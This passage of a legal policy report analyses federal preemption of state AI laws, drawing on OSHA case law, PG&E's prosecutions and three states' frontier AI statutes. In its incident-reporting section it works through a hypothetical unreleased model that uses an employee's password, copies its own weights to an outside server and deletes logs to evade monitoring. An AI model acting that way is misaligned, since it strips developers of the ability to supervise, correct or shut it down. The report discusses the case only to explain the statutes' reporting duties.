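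*Gade* should worry supporters of state AI laws because Congress had invited the states to take part. No sentence in Section 18 declares state laws void, but five justices found preemption, largely because the Act set out how states could apply for a role. A federal AI statute that let states apply to run their own programmes could preempt every state rule not submitted for approval, unless Congress also let states keep supplementing the federal rules.

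Illinois had also argued that its licences protected the public as well as workers. The Supreme Court replied that federal law preempts a state law that "directly, substantially, and specifically" regulates safety at work, even if the law has a second purpose. It exempted laws of general applicability, such as traffic and fire rules, which treat workers as members of the public. Kennedy agreed, which gave this part of the opinion a majority. Manslaughter and battery laws fit the exemption easily, so *Gade* left the earlier rulings on state prosecutions in place.

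The exemption can cover fairly specialised laws. In 2011 a federal judge upheld New York City's crane regulations as laws of general applicability. Crane accidents endanger pedestrians as well as builders, but the regulations directly govern a hazard that OSHA also regulates.

### States that run their own programmes

A state that wants stricter standards than OSHA's can set them through an approved plan. The state's standards and enforcement must be "at least as effective" as the federal ones, and its programme must cover the state's public employees. If the Labor Department approves the plan, state standards replace the federal ones, and federal money can cover up to half the programme's running costs. OSHA can keep enforcing its own rules in the state until at least three years' experience shows that the state's programme works. The department can withdraw its approval.

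About half the states have OSHA-approved workplace safety plans. California's covers private employers, while those of New York and Illinois cover only public employees. A state whose plan covers private employers can adopt stricter rules than OSHA's on hazards such as work in confined spaces. Other states can't regulate confined spaces in private workplaces, because OSHA already has a standard for them. They can still make rules on heat, because OSHA had no heat standard as of 2024, according to Open Casebook's *When can states step in?*.

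The state-plan approach looks attractive for AI because Congress could set minimum duties for frontier developers and let any state with a competent agency take over enforcement. A state could then be stricter without exposing companies to two regulators. But workplaces have fixed locations, so a state that runs a plan regulates the workplaces inside its borders. A model trained in San Francisco may have users in every state, and a California plan would in effect cover most of the industry. The OSH Act also allows state standards that differ from federal ones for products sold across state lines only if "compelling local conditions" require them, and it's hard to think of a local condition that would make a frontier model more dangerous in one state than in another.

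Congress treated mines differently. They have their own federal safety law, which lets states add stricter rules, and in West Virginia state and federal inspectors visit the same mines. This arrangement is much closer to what supporters of state AI laws want, and they could cite it as evidence that state and federal regulators can oversee the same industry.

### Which side a safety framework is on

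After these cases, a state can punish an employer for a worker's death but may lose the power to set the safety standard that might have prevented it. State laws that require AI developers to publish safety frameworks are standards of this kind. They apply to a small group of companies and prescribe a practice in advance, as the Illinois licences did, and a developer can break them without hurting anyone. If Congress copied the OSH Act for AI and a federal agency then issued a rule on frameworks, that rule would probably preempt the state requirement, even if a developer could easily comply with both.

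Until a federal standard exists, the same reasoning protects the states, since section 18 lets them regulate any hazard that OSHA has left alone.

The nearest precedent is about disclosure. In the 1980s several states passed right-to-know laws, which required companies to tell workers about the chemicals they handled. OSHA then issued its own standard, which displaced the laws of states without approved plans, including some that were considerably stronger. However, a federal appeals court held in 1985 that New Jersey's law was displaced only where it protected workers in manufacturing, since OSHA's authority covered only workplaces. A state AI law could not count on a similar distinction, because federal and state AI rules would probably both aim to protect the general public rather than separate groups.

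If a state had to choose which AI duty to defend against federal preemption, incident reporting would be a better choice than licensing. OSHA's own record-keeping rules are regulations rather than standards, and state requirements on the same matters remain valid under *Gade*. Open Casebook warns that the boundary between regulations and standards is hard to draw, partly because courts treated the chemical-information rule as a standard. But a duty to report an accident after it happens looks more like record-keeping than like a licence.

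Frameworks could also serve as evidence in a homicide case, whichever government required them. Prosecutors have to prove what the defendants knew. The Pymms had been warned about mercury and had concealed a room full of it, which made their knowledge much easier to prove. A framework is a company's written account of the dangers it takes seriously and the tests it promises to run. If a developer skipped a promised test and someone died as a result, its framework would be strong evidence that it had recognised the risk.

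### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility for much of northern California, has been convicted under both state homicide law and federal safety rules. On 9 September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. Federal prosecutors charged the company with obstructing the federal investigation and breaking pipeline safety rules, including duties to keep records and to assess threats to old pipes, but not with the deaths. In 2016 a jury convicted it of six felonies. The judge imposed the maximum fine of $3 million, five years of probation and an outside monitor.

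PG&E was still on probation on 8 November 2018, when a worn hook on one of its old transmission lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The local district attorney prosecuted the company under ordinary criminal law. In June 2020 it pleaded guilty in state court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, and paid a fine of about $3.5 million.

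These were separate disasters, so the company never had a double jeopardy argument. The cases show the two governments punishing different things. The federal convictions were for process failures that would have been crimes even if the pipe had held, while the state convictions were for deaths, which the prosecutor could charge without a statute written for utilities.

California could also regulate pipeline safety directly. Federal pipeline law allows a state with federal certification to add stricter safety rules for pipelines inside its borders, and in 2015 the state's utility regulator penalised PG&E $1.6 billion over San Bruno, hundreds of times more than both criminal fines together. A company can't go to prison, and a fine of a few million dollars does little to deter one with billions in yearly revenue. If federal law left states only their homicide statutes to use against an AI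 company, they might keep the weaker of the two powers, unless prosecutors could also prove a case against individual executives.

### Criminal investigations of AI companies

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have charged an AI developer with a crime. Florida has come closest. In April its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, and Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm others,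 its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff. According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI spokeswoman called the shooting a tragedy but said the company bore no responsibility and had proactively shared information with law enforcement.

Preemption would be a weak defence to such a charge. The law on aiding a crime applies to everyone, Congress has set no standard for how a chatbot must respond to a dangerous user, and the Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Garcia* that overlap with federal law alone does not displace a state crime.

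Proof is the bigger problem. Someone who aids a crime must generally intend it to happen, and nobody at OpenAI is likely to have wanted a shooting. Manslaughter by extreme carelessness would be easier to apply to a company, and the subpoenas cover records likely to show what OpenAI knew about violent users and what it told its staff to do. But the managers at Chicago Magnet Wire walked past the exposed workers every day, and a judge acquitted them. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so its managers were much further from any one conversation.

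The Alabama Attorney General's Office also announced an inquiry into OpenAI in August over a data breach (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Few state criminal laws target AI developers. The frontier AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois rely on civil penalties, and no state appears to have made it a crime in itself to develop a model carelessly. In March, Florida raised the penalty for AI-generated sexual images of children, but the two cases its attorney general cited are against individuals. One ended in a prison sentence and the other is still pending.

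Florida is also suing OpenAI in a civil case that began on 1 June. In late September, Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary order (Rohrer (2026), *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had additional safety measures in place (Kveglis (2026), *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the condition as independent guardrails and adds that Florida also wants minors kept off ChatGPT.

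Florida's civil request is more likely to be preempted than its criminal investigation into the shooting. A conviction would punish OpenAI for something that had already happened. An order halting new models until a judge is satisfied with the safeguards would work much like an Illinois crane licence, because the state would be deciding what a company must do before it may proceed. Florida can ask for such an order while Congress has set no standard. Under a federal AI statute built like the OSH Act, OpenAI's lawyers would probably cite *Gade* against the order, and they would have a good argument even if every claim in the lawsuit rested on a law that binds all businesses.

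## The frontier AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a powerful enough model, whereas a prosecutor can charge an AI company with manslaughter only after someone has died.

### Three laws from one template

California's law, SB 53, was the state's second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

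Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the original with text close to California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

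*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that followed what companies already did had become law. Governors Newsom and Pritzker both pointed to federal inaction. Newsom's signing statement offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported.

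The template reflects the view that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, since acting too early may entrench a bad policy and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while officials check the companies' claims and gather information for later laws.

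### Who is covered and what they owe

All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if they could, how it protects the model from theft, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

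"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

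Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A model card, the technical description that companies often publish with a model, can serve as the report. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

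The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties. The terms below come from the copy of SB 53 in the legal archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
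| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
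| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure 2027, framework and audit 2028 |

Illinois's audit is the largest addition. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied and where it has deviated. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

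California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports. In California, but not Illinois, once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

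In all three states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot collect a penalty from it under that clause. This gap may matter because a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model long before its revenue passed $500 million.

Only California's law has been fully in force during 2026, so questions about enforcement mostly concern that state. In November, Singer and colleagues treated California as still beginning implementation, with choices to make about how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Outsiders can see little of the reporting because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary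 each year. A penalty would be easier to see because the attorney general must bring a civil action to recover one.

### Clauses written for a future federal law

In case Congress acts, all three states' laws let a developer satisfy certain state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) calls this arrangement interoperability.

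California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk if its incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California. If a developer declares to the office that it will follow the designated federal standard, the state treats it as complying with the incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard. A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops qualifying.

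New York copied this mechanism but also requires a developer that reports to federal officials to send the state a copy at the same time.

In Illinois, compliance with a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole Act, but the test for designation is harder to meet. The federal standard must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal reporting law without audits might therefore replace California's incident report but leave every Illinois duty in place.

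Unlike the Petite policy, these clauses would give a developer a defence in court if it had followed a designated federal rule. A designated document can be mere guidance, so a developer that chose the federal route could face a state penalty for failing to meet a standard that no federal official could enforce.

California made several other concessions to federal authority. Its Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, and must follow federal definitions as far as they are consistent with the law's purposes. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, or where federal law preempts it. The preemption exception adds little, since the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect, but the contract exception means a military supplier does not have to argue over whether a contract can displace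 state law.

All three laws also make smaller allowances. Lawful federal activity can't count as a catastrophic risk. A developer may redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. State officials can pass incident reports to federal agencies. In California and Illinois, the whistleblower protections also cover employees who go to a federal authority.

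The right to redact applies to documents that a developer publishes, and California's incident-reporting section contains no equivalent. If federal officials classified the details of an incident, the developer would have to rely on the section's requiring only a "short and plain statement", or argue that federal secrecy law preempted any duty to disclose more.

### How these duties differ from crimes

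Enforcing a safety framework would be very different from enforcing a robbery law. In a robbery case, the state has written the rule, someone has broken it at a particular time and place, and the police can usually find a person who lost something.

California lets each developer decide in its own framework which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them, instead of specifying how safe a model must be. The developer therefore defines its own violations, whereas no penal code lets the people it governs define the offence. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer departs from its framework, but the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

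A breach is also weak evidence that anyone was in danger. A developer with a harmless model must produce the same documents as one with a dangerous model, and a developer whose model contributes to a disaster may have complied with every duty. Violations are hard to count too. Unlike a robbery, the lack of a framework continues over time, and California's penalty cap applies "per violation" without a rule for deciding whether a month's delay is one violation or thirty. New York and Illinois set a daily fine of $1,000, but only for failures involving the disclosure statement.

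Nobody outside the company is likely to notice a breach of this kind, and neither New York nor Illinois lets private individuals sue over one. A state relies on reports from the company, its auditors or its staff, which explains why the drafters in California and Illinois included whistleblower provisions.

These contrasts are real, but criminal law also imposes process duties. Terance Gamble's gun offence had no victim, and some of PG&E's federal felonies concerned records. The greater difference is territorial. A state normally needs some part of a crime, or its effects, to fall within its borders. Alabama and Georgia could both prosecute in *Heath* because the victim was kidnapped in Alabama and her body was found in Georgia. A frontier developer trains a model once, perhaps in data centres in several states, writes one framework and posts it on one website. Every state where people use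 the model could claim a connection at least as strong as Georgia's. The dual sovereignty rule, which normally involves two governments, could then involve all fifty states and the federal government.

New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which includes almost any model sold nationwide. California's SB 53 and the reporting section of Illinois's law have no such clause. As written, SB 53 would require a Texas company to tell California about an incident that began and ended in Texas. A court would probably require some link to California before enforcing that duty, and developers could also challenge it under the dormant Commerce Clause.

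The same feature makes duplication less burdensome. Two prison sentences for one gun can double a person's time in prison, whereas a developer can meet two laws requiring the same published framework with a single document. Problems arise when the required contents differ, for instance if one state demanded details that another government wanted kept secret. For process duties, then, agreement between governments on the rules matters more than restraint in enforcing them, while in criminal law restraint usually matters more.

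The laws most resemble criminal law in their ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, the state doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. A developer has a defence only if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still lead to a penalty.

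The statutes also use criminal law in their definitions. One way a risk can count as catastrophic depends on whether a model's unsupervised conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. No state can convict the model, but the answer may determine what its developer has to report. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois resemble licences. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The state can't refuse a statement that meets the requirements, so the rule is milder than the training requirements in *Gade*. Under a federal statute modelled on the OSH Act, though, it would be among the first provisions a developer challenged.

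### One deception and three reports

Suppose that a large frontier developer has offices in San Francisco and New York, and engineers in both use an unreleased model to write code. The company has barred the model from the open internet and logs what it does. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the engineers discover that the model used an employee's password to reach a server outside the company, started copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) there, and deleted the log entries that would have revealed this. This did not happen during a test, and nobody has been harmed.

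The statutes define four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which is worded the same way in all three states, is a frontier model using deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

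The unreleased model qualifies as a frontier model because the definition depends on computing power, not on release. Falsifying the logs deceived the developer, and its purpose was to defeat monitoring. A model that lied only to a customer wouldn't be covered. The exception for evaluations doesn't apply, and it probably wouldn't have applied even during an ordinary coding test, since such a test isn't designed to elicit deception.

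The last element is the hardest to apply. A model that hid a failed software test to make its work look better would also be deceiving its developer, but nobody would say that this made fifty deaths more likely. A model copying its weights to an outside server would be much stronger evidence of increased risk, because the developer could not supervise or switch off a copy it didn't control. Even then, the developer must first judge, before any regulator knows of the behaviour, whether it materially raised the risk of a disaster on the scale the statutes require. Two honest developers might disagree about this.

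This example assumes that the engineers had enough facts by noon on Monday to reasonably believe that the incident qualified, and that the Illinois reporting duty has taken effect, as its disclosure duty has. The reports to New York and Illinois would be due by noon on Thursday 4 March. California's would be due on 16 March, 15 days after discovery. If the engineers found an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, for example because the model had also entered a hospital's systems, all three laws would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

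New York's deadline is ambiguous. It runs from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A slow-moving company might argue that it can wait for a formal determination. Illinois allows only the reasonable-belief trigger, so a developer that meets the Illinois deadline doesn't need that argument in New York.

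A single report could serve all three states. It would give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and a note that the model was in internal use. If the company sent it by Thursday noon to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the New York office, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois, it would meet every deadline. But a report to Illinois alone would not satisfy California, even though Illinois's deadline is stricter, because the equivalence clauses recognise federal rules but not other states' rules.

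The company's next summary of internal-use risks would presumably also have to cover any assessment of what the model did. If the company had promised in its framework to suspend a model that evaded monitoring, and its engineers kept using the model, that would be a separate violation.

If the company told no one, each attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total. If the company had already broken the New York and Illinois laws, the caps there would rise to $3 million each, and the total would be $7 million. A public claim that no model had ever got past its monitoring would be another violation in each state. A company with no earlier violations could owe up to $10 million for the silence and the false claim together if New York and Illinois treated the claim as a later violation, or $6 million if they treated both as first violations. None of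 the laws requires a court to subtract what another state has collected. For any company large enough to face these penalties, $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue.

The developer would have had no duty to report if the model had broken into an outside company's database openly, with accurate logs, injuring nobody and causing less than $1 billion in damage, because the incident would have met none of the four definitions. Singer and colleagues list unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that have become documented events since SB 53 passed, and they argue that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Under the present definitions, a developer could leave some of the most informative cases unreported.

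### A costly patchwork or a common standard

Critics of state AI laws often describe them as a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law-firm briefing, that the Illinois Act adds to an emerging patchwork. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin calls the result a "50-state tollbooth problem" and compares it to the medieval Rhine, where traders had to stop and pay every toll, however small.

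The burden of complying with all three frontier laws is fairly low so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one regulatory template. The Carnegie Endowment made a similar point about New York's law, which it contrasted with the feared patchwork of state rules on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and child safety. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sympathetic to business, identifies the common core as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The worked example supports the case for convergence, since reporting to the second and third states only requires adding a few addresses to an email,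 though lawyers in each state would probably want to review it first.

Illinois's audit requirement is the main exception, and the cost argument is strongest there. The technology trade group CCIA objected to a suggestion that New York's RAISE Act should require independent audits, arguing that they would impose inflexible costs without making anyone safer. It noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lets companies use internal assessments instead. The cost objection is plausible, but the safety claim is harder to accept, because a state that enforces a company's own framework has few other ways to find out whether the company follows it.

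The statutes could also raise costs for businesses that don't train models. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules for frontier models affect the smaller firms that build on them. The group gives no reason to think that a framework or incident report would raise these firms' costs much, but a delayed release or a withdrawn model could.

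Some critics instead object that state AI laws affect people in other states, a problem that convergence makes worse. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reason magazine that state experiments work only while they stay contained: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". His example was a California privacy rule on automated decisions that made companies across the country redesign their products. In the same article, Will Rinehart, also of the American Enterprise Institute, predicted that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would become the national standard in practice. On this view, three identical laws are no better than three different ones, because legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield are still setting rules for people in Ohio who can't vote them out.

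Supporters largely accept the description and see it as an advantage. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the Illinois one. According to MultiState, OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which large states lay the foundation for a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live. If so, Ohioans would get the benefits of the three laws, and pay any resulting increase in model prices, without their state having passed one.

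The weight of that objection depends partly on what the laws require. A published framework gives an Ohio customer more information and doesn't stop the company selling anything in Ohio. If California forbade the release of certain models, it would be deciding for Ohio, which might have chosen differently. The present laws are mostly of the milder kind, although New York and Illinois do forbid unregistered companies to operate in those states.

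California and Illinois both bar their cities and counties from writing their own frontier AI rules, so that a developer doesn't face one set of rules in Chicago and another in Springfield. Congress could also cite uniformity as a reason to override the states.

The states' present agreement may not last. New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation if it decides they would help safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, and if the legislature raised the computing threshold while the other two states kept 10^26, some models would be frontier models in New York and Illinois but not in California. No agency coordinates the three laws, and none of the legislatures has promised to keep its text in line with the others.

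## The federal executive's challenge to state AI laws without an act of Congress

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which instructs federal agencies to work against state AI laws. Earlier that year Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so Trump had no statute to enforce and relied on lawsuits, grant conditions and agency policy statements.

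### Executive Order 14365

In the official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He also accused states of making companies build ideological bias into their models. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

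A draft leaked in November had also criticised California's SB 53 and dismissed its concern with catastrophic risk as speculative. Trump signed a version without either point. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the change made a federal attack on SB 53 "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain".

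Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include, at a minimum, laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, including the First Amendment. A hostile official could put SB 53 in the disclosure category, since most of its duties involve publishing or reporting information.

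The order also uses federal money to put pressure on states. Congress created a $42.45 billion programme in 2021 to extend broadband, and more than $21 billion of it may not be spent on building networks. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for that remaining money, as far as federal law allows. The order told other agencies to consider whether they could deny grants to states with conflicting AI laws unless those states promised not to enforce them. Bullock thinks these conditions are the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. The anticommandeering rule doesn't stop Congress from paying a state to drop a law, but agencies can attach only the conditions that Congress has authorised. The threat is also weakest in California and New York, where it would matter most for frontier AI. Bullock notes that they need broadband money much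 less than small states with large rural populations do.

Finally, Trump asked two advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws. The draft was to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure, and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Bullock points out that these exemptions limit only the draft law, so the task force can still sue over a child safety statute.

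### What the agencies have done

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. Under the Justice Department's founding memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Attorney General or a designee chairs the group, and its members include lawyers from the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office.

The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March. S&P Global reported that in February two members of the House urged the department to include New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's law. It is unclear whether the department published the list, and two of the order's other tools depend on it. The broadband condition applies only to states with listed laws. The order gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days after publication to start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting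 state laws.

An FCC standard would threaten the frontier statutes most directly, because those statutes mainly require reporting and disclosure. But the FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and nobody has shown that Congress gave it power over how companies train AI models. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a case about telephone equipment, the Supreme Court held that the agency could preempt state rules only if Congress had given it that power.

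On 1 July, nearly four months late, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published only a proposed version of the policy statement that Trump had ordered. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the FTC would use its power over deceptive business practices against companies that steer a model towards undisclosed aims. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends this to companies that steer a model to obey a state law such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a consumer protection law deceives nobody and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws.

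The FTC also undercut its own claim of conflict when it accepted that a company may avoid deceiving customers by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do. A company could therefore comply with both governments by following the state's rule and disclosing that it had done so. The frontier statutes are even further from the FTC's concern because they require documents and reports and do not regulate a model's answers.

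Neither the Justice Department nor any developer appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 in court. Bullock had predicted that the task force would find few good targets, because companies would already have sued over any state law that was expensive to obey and plausibly preempted. The order does not seem to have deterred state legislators. Six months after it was issued, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

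In November the Justice Department created another task force, which coordinates the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### xAI against Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that help decide matters such as loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. The law required developers of these "high-risk" systems to disclose certain information and to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

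On 9 April xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. It made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* summarises the company's free speech argument that developing a model is a form of expression and that Colorado was in effect forcing it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. xAI also quoted Colorado's own politicians, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis had expressed "reservations" when he signed the bill, and Weiser had voiced similar concerns.

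On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called it the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits how far a state may treat people differently by race or sex. In its announcement, it objected that the law required companies to prevent disparate impact, meaning unintended unequal results for a protected group, and exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department alleged that Colorado was both compelling and authorising discrimination. The department seems to reason that a company can even out unintended differences between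 groups only by taking race or sex into account.

This claim alleges a conflict with the Constitution itself rather than preemption by a federal statute, so it would be just as strong or weak if Congress had never legislated on discrimination or AI. After the preemption ruling in *Nelson*, states could have enforced their sedition laws again if Congress had stopped regulating sedition. But Congress could not revive a state law that violated equal protection, and it probably could not pass the same law itself, since courts apply nearly the same principle to the federal government.

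An equal protection ruling would also leave SB 53 intact, because the law does not ask anyone to consider race or sex. The free speech argument could apply to it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and disinformation, because the reports forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against having to publish its views on which AI capabilities are catastrophic. It would have a much weaker case against having to file incident reports, because they mostly state facts.

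Colorado did little to defend the old law. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because state legislators might replace the law before it took effect, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado may not penalise or investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. According to HR Dive (2026), the order has xAI filing that request or a new complaint within 28 days after Colorado adopts new rules or a new law.

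On 14 May Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. For the first three years, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix an alleged violation before enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC judged that the rewrite removed many of the disputed provisions and might make some or all of the claims moot.

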